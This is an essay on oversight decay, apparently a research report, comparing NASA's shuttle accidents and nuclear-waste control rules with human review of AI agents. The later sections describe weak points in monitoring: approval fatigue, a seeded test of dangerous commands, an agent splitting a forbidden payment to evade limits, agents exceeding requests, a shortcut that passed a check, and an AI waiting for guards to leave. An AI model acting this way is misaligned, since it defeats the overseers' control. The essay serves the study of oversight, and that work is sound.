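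In 1995, an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed much less NASA oversight. NASA's independent safety panel replied that this smacked of complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to defend having government and contractor teams check each other's work. NASA followed Kraft's advice, and in 1996 it signed a contract that gave one company, United Space Alliance, many of the inspections that NASA employees had done. The company had to meet safety targets before it could earn performance fees, and it kept 35 per cent of any savings.

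In 2000, after two close calls on one flight, a review team warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". The team wanted NASA's safety staff to become independent overseers again instead of auditors. By then NASA had realised that the staff cuts had gone too far and had started hiring.

Schedule pressure increased anyway. The White House had put NASA on a kind of probation over the space station's costs, and managers treated launching one station module on 19 February 2004 as the test of their credibility. Delaying the next shuttle flight beyond early December 2002 to investigate the foam would have made that date impossible to meet.

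These changes do not prove that the cuts caused the accident. A 1994 review found that NASA had made its early savings mostly through greater efficiency. The board found no evidence that combining the contracts had by itself added technical risk, and it saw no simple answer to whether tight budgets had made the shuttle unsafe. Its more limited conclusion, that the programme was "operating too close to too many margins", seems right, since a smaller workforce can do every required task and still have nobody free to study a problem that is not yet urgent.

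### Did NASA forget?

The board thought NASA lacked institutional memory, and its best evidence is the contrast between 1988 and 2003. After the Atlantis strike, investigators recommended changing the design to reduce debris and keeping better records of tile damage, but NASA did not improve the records. In October 2002, the tank's manager wrongly told colleagues that the ramp's design had not changed in years. NASA had also operated under a hiring freeze for most of the 1990s, so older staff had few newcomers to teach.

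However, many people at NASA remembered Challenger and said so. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, argued that moving control back to Johnson would restore the flawed structure of 1986. He lost the argument and resigned. In 2002 he returned as head of the safety office, and that October he examined the case for flying with the foam problem. Few people were better placed to remember the Rogers Commission's advice, but the review ended by calling the problem an accepted risk, and the launch went ahead.

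Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter on history as a cause. It traces both accidents to decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders, which shaped the organisation and, in turn, the choices of its engineers and managers. On this view, people in 2003 faced much the same incentives as people in 1986. A delay had immediate, visible consequences, whereas a small increase in risk usually had none.

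NASA may also have remembered the wrong lesson from Challenger. It learned that rubber seals could fail in cold weather, and it redesigned the joint. But foam belonged to a different team and had a different history, so an engineer could know every detail of the O-ring failure without seeing that marking foam loss as an "accepted risk" repeated the same failure.

If NASA's problem was forgetting, it needed better training, searchable records of past damage, and a rule that nobody could close a case without comparing it with earlier ones. A problem with incentives instead required giving the decision to someone who was not responsible for the schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted in Warwick), and the board recommended an independent engineering authority with control over technical requirements and waivers.

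Forgetting explains some of the poor analysis in 2002 and 2003, but incentives explain more of the decay. People warned against nearly every important change, often by mentioning Challenger, but the changes went ahead. During Columbia's flight, engineers suspected the danger but lacked the authority to get the shuttle photographed. Better records would have strengthened their case but not given them that authority. By contrast, few of the nuclear inspectors who narrowed their task to declared material seem to have noticed that they had stopped looking for anything else.

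Independence is not a permanent solution either. The Rogers Commission had recommended something similar in 1986, but NASA adopted the title without granting the authority. In a report published by SpaceRef, reviewers who assessed NASA's return to flight after Columbia wrote that organisational and behavioural concerns were "still pervasive". An independent authority probably needs its own budget and staff, so that the programme it restrains cannot gradually take them away.

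### Six warheads nobody missed

The US Air Force had a comparable failure without an accident. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The ground crews who loaded them believed they carried no warheads. Several people should have caught the mistake, but the crew member who inspected the missiles before take-off checked only those under the other wing, which were unarmed. It took about a day and a half for anyone to notice that the warheads were missing.

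In 2008 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and a task force under former defence secretary James Schlesinger both blamed a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission after the Cold War. NASA's staff had repeatedly recorded their hazard and argued about it, but at Minot people had stopped properly doing checks that still existed on paper, so an auditor would have found no growing file of waivers. A seeded test, with a dummy warhead in the wrong place, would have been more likely to expose the problem.

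### What an outsider could have counted

Investigators chose the warning signs at NASA after they knew the outcome, and many organisations probably show similar signs without having a disaster. The signs are more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting an accident. Several of those at NASA would have been visible years before the disaster.

The total number of waivers is a poor warning sign, because every Criticality 1 part on the shuttle needed one. A more worrying sign is a manager renewing a waiver after the evidence has got worse, as Mulloy did. An auditor could also look for investigations that aren't due until after the next launch. NASA first gave its engineers until after the next planned flight to explain the foam loss of October 2002, then let the deadline slip past a second flight, although the problem could affect both.

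Repeat anomalies are useful only if someone counts them against all flights, including the uneventful ones. Marshall had the data on its seals, and its head of quality assurance later said that the trend "jumps off the page" once someone puts the figures together. Spotting such trends was part of the safety and quality staff's job, but nobody did the analysis. Relabeling a recurring problem, for instance from anomaly to maintenance issue, should prompt a new review unless engineers have found and fixed the cause.

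Staff numbers can hide how little attention a hazard receives. Before Challenger, NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth, about a third of a full-time job in total. Auditors should count the hours spent on each hazard as well as vacancies, and ask which skills only one person has. Resignations like O'Connor's, and recent departures from AI companies, are easier to see than a shortage of hours but harder to interpret, because outsiders rarely know what the alternatives were.

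An auditor should also find out who can stop a launch, and when they last did so against the programme's wishes. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before Challenger's final launch. The Rogers Commission heard many hours of testimony before it realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

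## Nuclear waste sites: rules that assume the watchers will leave

NASA's reforms after Challenger depended on people whom later managers could move, overrule or stop paying for. American regulators of radioactive waste have assumed since the 1980s that a disposal site will eventually lose its guards too. They still require guards, but the site's designers must show that after 100 years the site would be safe without them.

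The regulators distinguish between active and passive protection. Active institutional control requires people to do work such as keeping others off the site, repairing it, monitoring it and cleaning up leaks. Passive protection can keep working when nobody is there. Some of it is physical, such as depth, rock and concrete. The rest consists of markers, archives and land-use restrictions, which help only if people read and obey them.

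### Two rules with the same limit

Low-level nuclear waste ranges from slightly contaminated hospital rubbish to highly radioactive reactor parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a state or the federal government to own the sites where it is disposed of. After closing a site, the operator normally stays for five years to check that it is stable, then hands it over to the owner, who must control access, monitor the site and do minor repairs. Under section 61.59 of the NRC's regulations, "institutional controls may not be relied upon for more than 100 years" after that handover. These rules do not cover high-level waste, large quantities of uranium tailings or the Department of Energy's own burial grounds.

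The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the other rule, which covers spent reactor fuel, high-level waste and waste contaminated with elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. Under *Assurance requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, operators should keep active control of a site for as long as practicable, but they may not count on that control in their safety calculations for more than 100 years after disposal. Sites that the NRC regulates are exempt, and the Code of Federal Regulations (1985) also excludes the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The rule therefore matters mainly for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the government buries plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work in a salt formation about 650 metres down. *Active institutional controls*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the limit for that site.

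Both limits were still in force in the summer of 2026. In June, the NRC (2026) proposed a major revision of its rules on low-level waste. The revision would let sites rely more on analysis of their own conditions and accept some waste that now has no disposal site. The American Nuclear Society (2026), which represents nuclear professionals, traces the revision to a 2005 decision and notes that the NRC's earlier attempts never produced a final rule.

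### Why 100 years?

The EPA first proposed letting designers count on active control for "a few hundred years". As it explained in the Federal Register in 1985, many commenters thought this was too long, so it returned to the 100 years it had considered in 1978. It doubted that such controls were reliable enough for as long as the waste stays dangerous, and it did not want long-term safety to depend on later generations taking action.

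The NRC's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement on 10 CFR Part 61* (1981) was more specific about what could go wrong: people might steal or deface the markers, knowledge of the hazard might end up in forgotten government files, and a future agency might release the site by mistake. NRC staff compared control periods of 50, 100, 150 and 300 years and found no "overly compelling numerical reason" to adopt any of them. Too short a period would make disposal very expensive, while too long a period would burden later generations. The staff believed controls would last at least 50 years and thought 300 was too long. They chose 100, which matched the EPA's figure and the general view at four regional workshops.

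The number was therefore an educated guess. Nobody had measured how long institutions keep guarding nuclear waste, and the oldest commercial site in the NRC's list had been licensed only since 1962. The guess is still useful because designers have to explain what will protect people after year 100.

### What the limit does to a design

For low-level waste, much depends on the "inadvertent intruder", someone who builds a house or grows food on the site without knowing what is underneath. The NRC's staff chose a guideline of 500 millirem a year for this person, somewhat less than the average American receives from all sources. Much of the early hazard comes from caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years. After *t* years, the share remaining is

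(½)^(*t*/30).

After 100 years, about 10 per cent of the radioactivity is left. If the waste would give an intruder 5,000 millirem a year on the day the guards take over, the dose would be about 500 a century later, so designers could put this waste in an ordinary shallow trench. If they could assume 300 years of guards, the same trench could take waste about 100 times as radioactive. Anyone who moved there in year 150 would then be protected only if the guards were still at work.

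The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982) sorts waste on this basis:

| Waste | When the hazard to an intruder becomes acceptable | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classes A and B | Within 100 years | Control of access until then |
| Class C | Within 500 years | Deeper burial, or a barrier such as concrete that should last 500 years |
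| More radioactive waste | After more than 500 years | Usually something other than a near-surface site |

Plutonium-239 decays so slowly that 99.7 per cent of it remains after a century. Designers of a plutonium repository have to estimate releases over 10,000 years, but they can assume guards will be present for only the first 100. After that, their estimates have to rely on the rock and the engineered seals to contain the plutonium.

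Markers and records get some credit for longer. Under *Passive institutional controls* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the EPA may let the Department of Energy assume that they make drilling into the New Mexico site less likely for up to several hundred years, but the department may never assume that they rule it out. The EPA allowed this credit partly because salt isolates waste very well but also attracts miners. If designers had to assume that everyone would forget the site, they might reject salt for rock that protects people less. The EPA also thought that a company organising a deep drilling project was more likely to find the records than someone doing ordinary surface work. That is reasonable, although the agency acknowledged that drillers sometimes hit things they would have avoided if they had checked existing information.

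### Giving the monitors something to see

Several commenters, including most of the states that responded, wanted people to monitor a repository long after closure, even if its design did not depend on monitoring. The EPA agreed, but it expected that the monitors, like the participants in Mackworth's experiments, would have little to detect. Even a poor repository probably would not leak measurably for hundreds of years, so a system that looked only for leaks would "not be detecting anything for several times the history of the United States". The agency doubted that anyone would maintain such a system long enough for it to be useful.

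It suggested measuring things that should change sooner. Operators could release harmless tracers into the groundwater and see whether they moved as slowly as predicted, or measure the slight rise of the ground as the waste heated the rock. A result that differed from the forecast would be an early warning. AI review teams could likewise predict how often a new model will make certain minor errors, and investigate if the count is well above or below the forecast.

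### Sites that need guarding indefinitely

The 100-year limits apply to planned disposal sites, not to land that the government contaminated while making nuclear weapons. According to the National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), 109 of the Department of Energy's 144 waste sites were unlikely ever to become clean enough for unrestricted use throughout. The department intended to rely on measures such as fences, land-use restrictions and monitoring for as long as the hazards lasted, in many cases indefinitely. The government was thus planning to depend on these measures for far longer than its own disposal rules would allow.

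The council's committee found no convincing evidence that such measures are reliable over the long term. It told planners to assume that many of the barriers and controls would eventually fail, and that much of what they believed about how the waste would behave might be wrong.

Its technical evidence is strong. Contamination at three large sites, in Washington state, Idaho and Nevada, moved very differently from how experts had expected. Elsewhere, engineers chose to pump out and treat polluted groundwater, hoping to restore it within a few years, but this often takes decades or even centuries. The National Research Council also notes that some sites, particularly in their early years, kept no record of what went into the ground, where, or how much. The case against institutions relies more on judgement, because nobody can study a large sample of waste sites that people have guarded for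 centuries.

The best-known failure of a land record happened at Love Canal, a filled-in chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. In 1953, the Hooker Electrochemical company sold the site to the local school board for one dollar, with a deed warning that chemical waste lay underneath. The board built a school there anyway, and developers built houses alongside. In 1978, after chemicals had seeped into basements, the state declared a health emergency and began moving people out. The warning was still in the deed after 25 years, but many of the families who moved in had never heard about it. The EPA took Love Canal off its list of priority sites in 2004. Its five-yearly reviews have found the containment working, but this depends on workers continuing to collect and treat the contaminated water.

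The committee advised removing contamination where possible instead of fencing it off, and planning for long-term care while the clean-up is under way. It wanted barriers that later workers could replace, secure funding, incentives for people to keep paying attention, and regular reviews of each plan. Department officials regarded long-term care as inherently cheap. The committee replied that such estimates leave out the cost of failures, such as waste reaching an aquifer.

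### Rolling stewardship

Some critics of permanent burial, including the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, think it is a mistake to plan for the guards to leave. They prefer rolling stewardship, in which people keep the waste where they can inspect and repackage it, and each generation trains and equips the next. If a sealed site leaks after everyone has left, nobody will notice until the damage is done. People still watching can replace a bad container and may eventually find a better way to handle the waste. An institution that expects to leave may also start neglecting the site early.

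The council's committee accepted part of this argument. It thought controls would not last without constant attention, and it wanted the people responsible for each site to keep looking for new technology that could reduce the hazard. But it also thought this attention would be very difficult to sustain.

Suppose one generation hands over to the next every 25 years, and each handover has a 99 per cent chance of success. The chance that all four in a century succeed is 96 per cent. For the 400 handovers in 10,000 years, it is

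0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or about 2 per cent. This overstates the danger, because people can resume care after a lapse, as they did at Love Canal. But families there had already lived beside the chemicals for years. Rolling stewardship is more convincing for a hazard that lasts a few generations, or one that nobody yet knows how to make safe, than as the only protection for plutonium.

The two approaches are mostly compatible, since the EPA told operators to keep watching the site for as long as practicable but to design it as though they would stop. The approaches conflict over access, because waste that is easy to inspect and repackage is usually easier for an intruder to reach. As a compromise, the EPA required only that later generations be able to recover the waste, even if that meant mining back down to it at great expense.

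### How long may an AI safety argument count on people?

A company might argue that its AI agent is safe because trained reviewers check what it does. Some developers set out such arguments in documents called safety cases. An equivalent of the 100-year rule would require the company to state how long it can assume the reviewers will remain competent, and what the agent will do after that.

The company could base the period on measurements instead of choosing a round number. Suppose its reviewers, working without their automated checker, catch 60 per cent of errors and flag 5 per cent of harmless items. In Gan and Gan's model that is a capability of about 3.33. If the safety argument requires them to catch at least 50 per cent, they need about 2.44. If they lose 10 per cent of their capability each quarter without practice, they will reach that minimum when

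3.33 × 0.9^*t* = 2.44,

which gives a *t* of about three quarters. The company could then count on these reviewers for nine months before testing them again. The figures are invented, but a company could measure its own. Replacing the model should end the period at once, because nobody would know how well the team could catch the new model's errors.

If the team has not passed a new test by the deadline, the agent should lose the powers that depended on the team's review. The company could sort the agent's tasks in advance, much as the NRC sorts waste. Summarising public documents might be acceptable unwatched. Writing software might continue behind limits that work without a reviewer, such as having no network connection and no way to deploy code. Tasks should stop if an alert person is the only thing preventing serious harm.

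These permissions should expire automatically, since a team that has stopped paying attention may also miss the deadline. Renewal should require a test result as well as a manager's signature, or it could become as routine as the waivers that kept the shuttle flying. The company also needs another way to do the work, or it will probably extend the deadline whatever the test shows.

The American Nuclear Society objected to the wording of the NRC's proposal that applicants "demonstrate" that an intruder "will not" receive too high a dose, because nobody can be that certain about how people will behave in the distant future. The society preferred to say that an assessment "projects" doses under certain assumptions. In the same way, an AI company could write that its agent is acceptably safe if reviewers catch half of its errors, and that its evidence supports this assumption only until a given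 date.

### Buried waste does not look for a way out

Most radioactive waste becomes less dangerous at a precisely known rate. AI systems have no such schedule, and one can become more dangerous when its owner gives it new tools or more authority. The closest parallel in nuclear waste is depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment, which grows more radioactive for over a million years as it decays into other elements. The 2005 decision that led to the NRC's long revision was about whether large quantities of depleted uranium required a change to the waste classes. Twenty-one years later, the NRC was still asking for comments. If AI regulators took that long to adjust their categories, the systems they meant to regulate would no longer be in use.

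An AI system with harmful aims could wait for the guards to leave, which waste cannot do, and it could learn when to act from an expiry date that left its powers in place. A concrete cover has to withstand water, roots and careless builders, but the limits on an AI agent may have to withstand something searching for gaps in them. Those limits are also made largely of software, which needs maintenance. A repository's owner knows roughly how much waste there is because waste does not copy itself, whereas shutting down one AI agent does not stop copies running elsewhere. A developer can also retrain a model, or a customer can give it a new job, and the original safety argument may no longer apply the next day.

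AI is easier to deal with than nuclear waste in one respect, because a company that controls every copy of a model can stop running it, while nobody can stop plutonium from being radioactive. The company therefore doesn't need a barrier that lasts 500 years, but its shutdown has to work even when the people responsible for it have stopped paying attention.

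## People approving AI agents: how scrutiny changes with use

Whether a safety argument based on human review holds depends on how people actually review AI agents. Today the reviewer is usually the person who assigned the task and wants it finished.

### What the overseer sees

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to move a customer database to a new server. The agent may first propose a plan, which the programmer can edit or reject. While it works, it may pause to ask permission to run a command. It also logs its commands and their results. When it finishes, it delivers the work, usually with a summary it wrote.

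Permission requests often show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Of 290 reports of agents damaging files, 31 involved uninformative requests like this one, and 80 involved users who had turned off permission requests.

Agents' logs are detailed, but few people have time to read them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents worked together to find which two American presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

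An agent's finished work is the easiest thing to check, but it can be right by luck. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the movements of a group of fruit flies but used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

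A person can oversee an agent by approving each action in advance, or by letting it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, but it requires a decision at every step. Interrupting requires fewer decisions, but the person has to notice the problem in time, and nobody can recall an e-mail that the agent has already sent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users of 5 of the 30 agents it covered could not easily intervene before the agent finished.

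People who approve actions one at a time can also miss the overall direction of the work. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked while staying within the permitted workspace.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93 per cent of the requests. By August 2026 they were accepting 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

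As with hospital alerts, a high acceptance rate proves little about how carefully people check, because most of the commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, but people may reject a plan because they want something different. The difference between the two rates is therefore only weak evidence that they approve dangerous commands without checking them.

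Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

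Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall in detection from 17 to 5 per cent comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. But about five in six fresh testers also missed the command, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem.

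### Thirty-six programmers and some code that looked fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check finished work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less once a tool had proved reliable, or when they were in a hurry. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only after something went wrong. One user became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

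The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code, and the programmers could read, edit or run it, or question the agent, before handing the code over. In each round, one piece of code was correct. Another had a visible failure, which the automatic checks caught and a comment exposed. The third had a silent defect that passed the checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

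They readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects that had a recorded result. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects.

| What the programmer did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
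| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it could not have found the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily show this. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the total was not zero.

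Programmers' confidence gave almost no warning of the defects they missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time spent on a task was more informative, since they averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, people get better at catching an agent's mistakes by learning the work rather than by spending longer supervising agents.

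The programmers improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. One said the results made them suspect a trap. No group went without seeing their results, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the improvement is an encouraging sign that people check better when they learn what they missed.

A visible failure may also have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, so a different set of defects could have produced an average very different from 39 per cent.

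### Maturing supervision or growing complacency?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this rises to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

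Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when needed. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It is reasonable to check the agent less if it is getting better.

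The same figures are also consistent with growing complacency. Users who interrupt have not necessarily caught a harmful action. They interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). If interruptions were unrelated to danger, a user who interrupted 9 per cent of turns would stop only about 9 per cent of the harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that some of the shift may come from the product's default settings. People who reach 750 sessions are also a self-selected group.

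Data from outside Anthropic give another reason not to equate user activity with good oversight. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent. Yet code written entirely by the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of code that users and the agent wrote together.

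In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviews spanned about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Written comments on the code fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last.

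Yu and colleagues think this looks more like habituation than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting as closely. That inference is shaky because comments usually point out problems, so better code would attract fewer of them even from a reviewer who read every line. A better argument is that approval rose more with each person's reviewing experience than with the date, which would be odd if the agents had simply improved. But reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality.

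To tell whether experienced users are supervising better or becoming complacent, researchers need to know what they miss. Researchers could plant harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users, and block each one before it took effect. If supervision improves with experience, experienced users should stop a larger share of these actions than new users do, even if they approve more of everything else. A smaller share would suggest complacency, however often they interrupt. For code review, researchers could give experienced reviewers a fixed set of submissions with known defects, so that improvements in the agents could not explain the results.

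Companies could routinely collect some supporting data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject, and whether they catch planted errors. Only the planted errors directly measure the hit rate, which is the share of errors people catch.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues argue that we should expect people who approve an agent's actions to become complacent. The job requires them to judge each action as an expert would, remember the plan and foresee the consequences, while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces material faster than they can read it, so they start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a fluent explanation is correct. Mitchell and colleagues also claim that overseers lose skill. The evidence for this is mixed, but the argument about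 attention does not depend on it.

Their most distinctive claim is that training could make this worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and may count an approval as a success. In an invented example, an agent can present the same flawed plan in two ways. Tired users approve it 60 per cent of the time when the agent points out an uncertain step, and 90 per cent of the time when it gives a confident summary. Training on approvals would favour the confident summary, which gives the next user less reason to look closely. This can happen even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

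Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. A related loop can run through a product's settings, without any training. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding tool that infers how much oversight a user wants. When a simulated user approved 19 of 20 requests, the tool inferred a preference for fewer check-ins and stopped requesting approval for low-risk plans. It sensibly kept the checks on security-sensitive files. But a real user might approve that often because they are tired or behind schedule, and the tool would then reduce oversight when scrutiny was already poor.

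They also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions is different from evaluating search results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply seems partly right. The programmers in the Dissanayake study adapted within one session, but only after somebody told them how they had done, and most users never get that feedback.

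Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt that they would solve the problem, because people need attention to use an explanation and a tired person may just find it reassuring. They also answer the objection that sufficiently well-aligned AI will not need overseers. Nobody has demonstrated such alignment, they reply, and training on human preferences cannot provide it if the humans have stopped looking carefully. That is a good reason to check approvals against an independent measure before training on them.

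### Which remedies have evidence?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, most from earlier research on people and automation. The table covers the main ones, including two of their own.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fewer requests, with limits set in advance | A test with 16 users, and simulations |
| Automated first review | Tests by Anthropic, including the one with 1,053 people |
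| Forced review of samples | Proposed for AI alerts, not yet tested |
| Rotating reviewers | Proposed for agents, not yet tested |
| Recording your own view before seeing the AI's | Tested on people taking AI advice, not on people overseeing agents |
| Enforced breaks | Tested in laboratories and on baggage screeners, with mixed results |
| Planted errors | Good evidence as a measurement, little as a way to improve detection |
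| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Checking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire | New proposal, untested |

An agent can make fewer permission requests if the user sets a limit once, such as forbidding access to files outside a project, and the agent asks only before exceeding that limit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a tool that works this way with 16 people. Beforehand, 3 of them said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. With the tool, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often. This suggests that many people will set sensible limits if the choice is easy, though 16 people are too few to show much about rare, dangerous actions.

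Agents can also evade limits. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent could always get a forbidden payment through by splitting it into small pieces, unless the system also capped the total. The simulations suggested that asking people for fewer approvals helps only if the remaining requests are the important ones.

**Automated first review.** A second AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. In Anthropic's seeded test, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6 per cent. A hurried person adds little as a backup to this check. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

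The commands in that test were clearly dangerous, and real ones can be subtler. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the automated review missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic said the review was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which the review allowed a deployment command that the user had requested but that also overwrote the program's source code. An automated reviewer that was first shown the command's effects in an isolated copy had enough evidence to block it.

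Automated review does well compared with switching off permission checks, which is how a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started by June 2026. Its weak point comes when it gets stuck. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then has to make unusually difficult decisions with little recent practice.

**Forced review of samples.** Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose but have not tested a system for submarine crews in which AI handles more cybersecurity alerts when the crew is busy. To keep crew members from approving the AI's decisions automatically, the system would periodically make them review some themselves. Reviewing a random 2 per cent of actions can catch at most about 2 per cent of the harmful ones, so the main benefit would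 be practice. Reviewers would probably learn more if the sample included some known errors and they saw their results afterwards.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of an agent's code. This is a reasonable response to their data, but they did not test whether fresh reviewers find more defects. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that freshness alone helps little. Rotation could also do harm if it replaced a reviewer who knew the code well with one who did not. A team might do better to rotate people between reviewing an agent's code and writing their own, which would also maintain the skill that helped in the Dissanayake study.

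Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, points out that overseers can face two nearly opposite problems: too much to check or too little to do. Reducing requests and automating review ease the overload but can leave people with too little to do. A team that adopts either measure should probably also add mandatory samples for people to review, few enough that they read each one properly.

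### Seven months is not twenty years

This evidence about people overseeing agents covers hours to months, not decades. The programmers and the paid testers each took part in a single study session, Anthropic's figures on experience come from accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Yu and colleagues had about seven months of reviews. A decline over seven months could continue, level off, or reverse if a serious accident frightened people.

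The job has also changed since some of these studies. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The experienced users in its February report had started on a product that asked them to approve each action, and any judgement they have may come partly from doing that. Many people who start now will skip that stage. Anthropic could plant the same harmful actions in the sessions of people who joined before and after the change, and compare how many each group stops. The groups would differ in other ways too, but repeating the test every year would begin to show whether people who never had to approve anything can learn to supervise well.

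## AI companies and regulators: overseeing models that change every few weeks

Anyone who repeats such a test every year will test people on a different agent each time. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it estimated that, on its mostly software tasks, the length models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months.

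The people, laws and treaties meant to control such models change much more slowly. In the table below, OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the company's halt time, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives its alert target, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives the timing of Anthropic's risk reports. The staff figures come from a 2025 report by the investment firm SignalFire and cover everyone at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, not only safety teams.

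| Clock | Length |
|---|---|
| One action by an AI agent | Often seconds |
| OpenAI halting a research job | 35 seconds from the decision to stop |
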